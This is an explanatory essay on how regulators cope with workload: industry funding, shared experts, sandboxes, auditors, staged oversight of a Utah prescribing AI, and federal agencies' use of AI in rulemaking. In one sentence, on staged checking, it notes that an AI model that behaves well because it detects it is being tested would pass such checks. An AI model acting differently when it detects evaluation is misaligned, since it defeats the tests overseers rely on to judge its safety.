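An agency can also become too dependent on a few payers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks until Congress abolished it, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to the office in 2007 and began paying its fees there instead.

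A regulator's dependence on industry money would be worse in frontier AI because a handful of developers would pay nearly all of it. Congress could reduce that dependence by collecting the money as a levy on revenue, setting the agency's budget itself, and giving developers no choice of regulator. The government would also be safer buying its own computing power for tests than accepting Anthropic's offer to provide it.

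### Sharing experts between agencies

An agency that needs a machine-learning engineer for six weeks a year can't sensibly hire one, but a central team can lend one out. Sharing staff this way also shortens waits, as in the earlier example of three merged agencies. Pooling only works for skills that several fields use, such as cryptography or model testing.

All the work that needs a shared team has to pass through it, so its managers should keep it well below full use to avoid long waits. A team of cryptographers that is always busy is too small, although a budget office will probably think it efficient.

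A central team is also easier for a new government to redirect. In January 2025 President Trump turned the US Digital Service into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. Within weeks the new managers had dismissed some of its technologists and others had resigned, so every agency that relied on them lost help at the same time.

### What sandboxes and auditors can do

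Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016. It accepted 50 of the 146 companies that applied in the first two rounds and gave each one a case officer. Figures on the hours this takes are hard to find. If each officer can handle five companies at a time, which is a guess, 50 companies would need ten officers, plus the specialists they consult.

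Ahern cites a World Bank finding that sandboxes use a lot of resources to help a few selected companies, while advice desks can help far more small companies, and sooner. She also notes that little research exists on whether sandboxes work, though some studies have found that investment in financial technology rises after a country opens one.

The EU's AI Act makes the staffing problem harder, because national authorities must give companies broad access to AI sandboxes and keep up with demand. They can't simply turn away two thirds of applicants, as the British did. But demand may be low, because officials can't relax the law for companies in a sandbox, and completing one doesn't give a product the presumption of compliance that following an approved standard would. Some countries may therefore staff sandboxes that few companies want to use.

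Sandboxes are a poor way to clear a backlog, but they are still worthwhile when regulators don't understand a technology, because officials learn from watching the tests.

Private auditors can take over some of the work. Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Auditing firms can pay market salaries, which government agencies can't, so they may attract people CAISI couldn't hire.

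Relying on auditors is risky because companies usually choose and pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in a two-year experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

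Illinois could copy all three changes cheaply, because it has few developers to audit. But a second inspector can check a smokestack reading, and there is no comparable measurement of whether a frontier model is safe. For the first few years, the audits will probably be most useful for showing whether developers followed their own published safety frameworks.

### Checking less as evidence builds up

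A government can also start with heavy checks and reduce them as a product proves itself. Utah began doing this in October 2026 with an AI from Nolla Health that can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

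If the AI makes a serious error in a share r of its prescriptions, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. So 100 patients without a serious error suggest that the error rate is below about 3 percent, and 500 suggest that it is below about 0.6 percent.

An error rate of 0.6 percent is tolerable for acne cream, but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. Sampling also finds rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 20, and one prescription in a thousand is dangerous. The physician would find a dangerous one about once a year, and by then about ten patients would have received one. Each stage should therefore include more patients when an error can do more harm.

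The method suits products that fail quickly and visibly. A gene therapy whose side effects appear after five years could pass every stage before anyone discovered them. An AI model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested would pass too.

Past results may also stop applying when a company updates its AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that a large enough change to an AI model used by an agency should require a new public procedure. A similar rule would suit Utah, with the count of 100 patients restarting after each major update.

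### What agencies do with AI

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The total was 69 percent higher than in 2024, according to a Brookings review that the Revolving Door Project quotes, but a few large agencies accounted for most of it.

The Department of Transportation intends to draft rules with Google's Gemini model. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He told colleagues that producing the draft itself shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter asked the audience for a topic and had Gemini write a proposed rule about it. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the regulatory text, which is the legally binding part of a rule.

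That omission probably reflects a quick demonstration more than the limits of AI, and the tools have improved since. Zerzan's standard of quality is a more lasting worry. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are left to notice an inadequate safety rule.

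Sorting public comments is a better use of AI. Contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). Staff can check the results by reading a sample of the comments. But agencies don't decide rules by counting comments for and against, and they need to find the one comment that contains a new study, which a label such as "opposed" doesn't reveal.

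The FDA's AI assistant, Elsa, summarises documents and helps to write reports. When the agency announced the project, it quoted a reviewer who said work that used to take three days now took minutes. CNN later reported that employees had caught Elsa citing studies that didn't exist. In December 2025 the FDA announced plans to use AI agents in reviews and inspections. Its reported uses of AI rose by 148 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). By July 2026 the commissioner who had pushed for wider use of AI, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left.

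Several other tools look for rules to repeal. The Treasury has one that also drafts the repeal documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The best documented is SweetREX, which DOGE pitched to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 2025. It sorts each section of a regulation into keep, delete or partly delete. Its instructions, in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), make deletion the default. Staff must write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool would delete, but only one sentence to overrule it and delete a section.

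TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections at HUD in under two weeks, and that one employee said it made several errors. Checking each section for an hour would take one person 27 weeks. DOGE estimated in a presentation that the tool would cut a 36-hour job to 2.4 hours. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the 36-hour baseline was "wildly incorrect", because reviewing comments often took weeks even for rules the department was rushing. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the documents don't show whether HUD repealed anything on the tool's advice.

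### How much time does it save?

All these figures are targets, projections or testimonials. A State Department official estimates that its chatbot saves people about two hours a week, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). That agrees with a British government trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, in which 20,000 officials reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But an evaluation by Britain's business department found no good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. The tools have improved a lot since those trials, so their figures are probably low for 2026. The trials also covered general office work, which may differ from rulemaking.

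Time spent checking AI's work reduces the time it saves. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that checking an AI-written rule and finding what it left out would probably take longer than having experts write the rule. This seems too pessimistic for sorting or summarising, but the argument is stronger for a safety rule, where a reviewer must understand the subject well enough to notice a missing hazard.

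The plans assume that staff will do this checking, but some agencies doubt they have enough people. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was talking about AI tasks in general, and he wanted to give the AI minimal privileges and monitor it constantly. That can work for network security, where monitoring may catch an error within minutes, but an error in a regulation may go unnoticed until someone sues or gets hurt.

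American law also requires agencies to make reasoned decisions and explain them. Former officials told Lee that courts may overturn rules written with AI, since people generally can't see how a model reached its conclusion. A student advocacy group has sued the Education Department for records of its suspected use of AI to answer comments. According to an article in *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, an agency generally can't buy a model under the usual federal purchasing rules for commercial products and still satisfy rulemaking law, because those rules don't let the agency compel the seller to disclose how it trained the model.

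A court reviews the agency's reasons, and an official who checks an AI's summary against the public comments can give those reasons without knowing how the model works, just as she can rely on a colleague. Caputo suggests that agencies document and test each AI system and that courts defer to those tests. An agency could reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so oversight work would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Courts would first have to accept this approach, and the Supreme Court has recently been giving agencies less deference.

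### The steps that stay slow

Suppose the tools work as well as their promoters hope. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the rest allows. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Pahlka cites a GAO estimate that rulemaking takes four years on average, which fits major rules better than routine ones. If the work that fills half of those 48 months were done ten times faster, it would take 2.4 months, but the other half would still take 24. The whole process would take about 26 months, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

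| Share of the 48 months that AI speeds up | Time if that share is ten times faster | Time if that share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37 months | 36 months |
| 50% | 26 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 13 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 9 months | 5 months |

Increasing the share of the process that AI can speed up matters far more than making the AI faster. The claim at the Department of Transportation was that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, but that wouldn't necessarily shorten the process by as much. Writing may fill most of the staff's hours, yet the draft may still spend most of the time waiting for someone to act on it.

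The OCC's stablecoin rule took 460 days, including 65 for public comments. If AI had made the other 395 days of work ten times faster, the rule would have taken about 105 days. If officials spent half of those 395 days deciding what they wanted, which AI can't speed up much, and only the other half went ten times faster, the rule would have taken about 282 days. Either would have met the one-year deadline.

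Some of the slow steps serve a purpose. The comment period gives people outside the agency time to find out that a rule affects them and gather evidence. Companies can now have an AI read a 376-page proposal in minutes, so they may need less than 60 days, but a fishing community or a patients' group still has to hold a meeting. Deliberation lets departments discover disagreements before a rule binds anyone. Court review protects people from an agency that exceeds its powers, and the delay before a rule takes effect gives companies time to prepare. A government that cuts these steps may have to do the work later, as the CFTC did with its derivatives rules.

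Other slow steps have no such justification. Pahlka describes a federal security law that lets software teams choose from about 300 protective measures. Compliance officers routinely require all 300 because nobody wants to be blamed for leaving one out, and this can add months or years to a project. At the Interior Department, drafts sat for months in the Solicitor's Office because the lawyers were busy. Agencies can cut delays like these without losing anything and without using AI.

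Amdahl's law also treats every wait as fixed, but waits for busy people shrink when those people work faster. The office in the earlier example can finish ten files a year and receives nine, so a file takes 12 months on average. If everyone there saves two hours in a 40-hour week and spends them on files, the office can finish about 10.5 a year, and the average time falls to about eight months. The same saving would shorten the average time very little in an office with plenty of slack.

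Zerzan called Transportation's approach "flooding the zone". However, if several departments follow it and send drafts to the White House reviewers in 30 days, the drafts will pile up at that stage unless the reviewers also get faster.

### Which side speeds up more?

AI also helps the people who send work to agencies, but an agency can keep up without growing as fast as its load. If an office can finish ten files a year and receives eight, a file takes six months. If arrivals double to 16, the office can keep the time at six months by raising its capacity to 18, an increase of only 80 percent. If capacity doubles too, the time falls to three months.

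For software flaws, the load has clearly grown faster, as NIST's queue showed.

The evidence on comments is mixed. Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it, according to Skerry. The comments may not have decided the vote, but they cost their sponsors very little. Large numbers of fake comments were submitted before generative AI, too. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Software could spot many of those because they repeated the same text. Fakes are harder to detect when AI words each one differently.

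Agencies can cope with mass comments more easily than the volume implies, because they have to answer arguments, not tally supporters and opponents. They can answer twenty thousand versions of one argument with one reply. The load would grow much more if AI let every opponent submit a different 80-page technical critique, because agency staff would have to answer each one for the rule to survive in court. Agencies already handle AI-written comments in different ways, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* of a discussion among practitioners, so some are more exposed to this risk than others.

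In RAPS's conference report *DIA*, FDA officials describe a growing number of drug submissions that use AI, without giving figures. Trials on patients limit how fast that number can rise, but the FDA's vacancies leave it already short of staff.

The load seems to be growing faster than agencies' capacity, and the reasons are mostly legal and organisational. A company can start using a new model the day it comes out, and no law requires the company to explain how it wrote its comment. An agency has to buy the tool, train people, check the output and be ready to defend it in court. The 3,611 reported uses don't contradict this, since a count of projects doesn't show how much work any of them does.

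Agencies can also discourage bad submissions. A fee for each application discourages companies from filing many weak ones in the hope that one gets through. Charging for public comments would be unfair to ordinary people, but an agency could catch many invented identities at almost no cost by emailing every commenter to confirm that they sent the comment.
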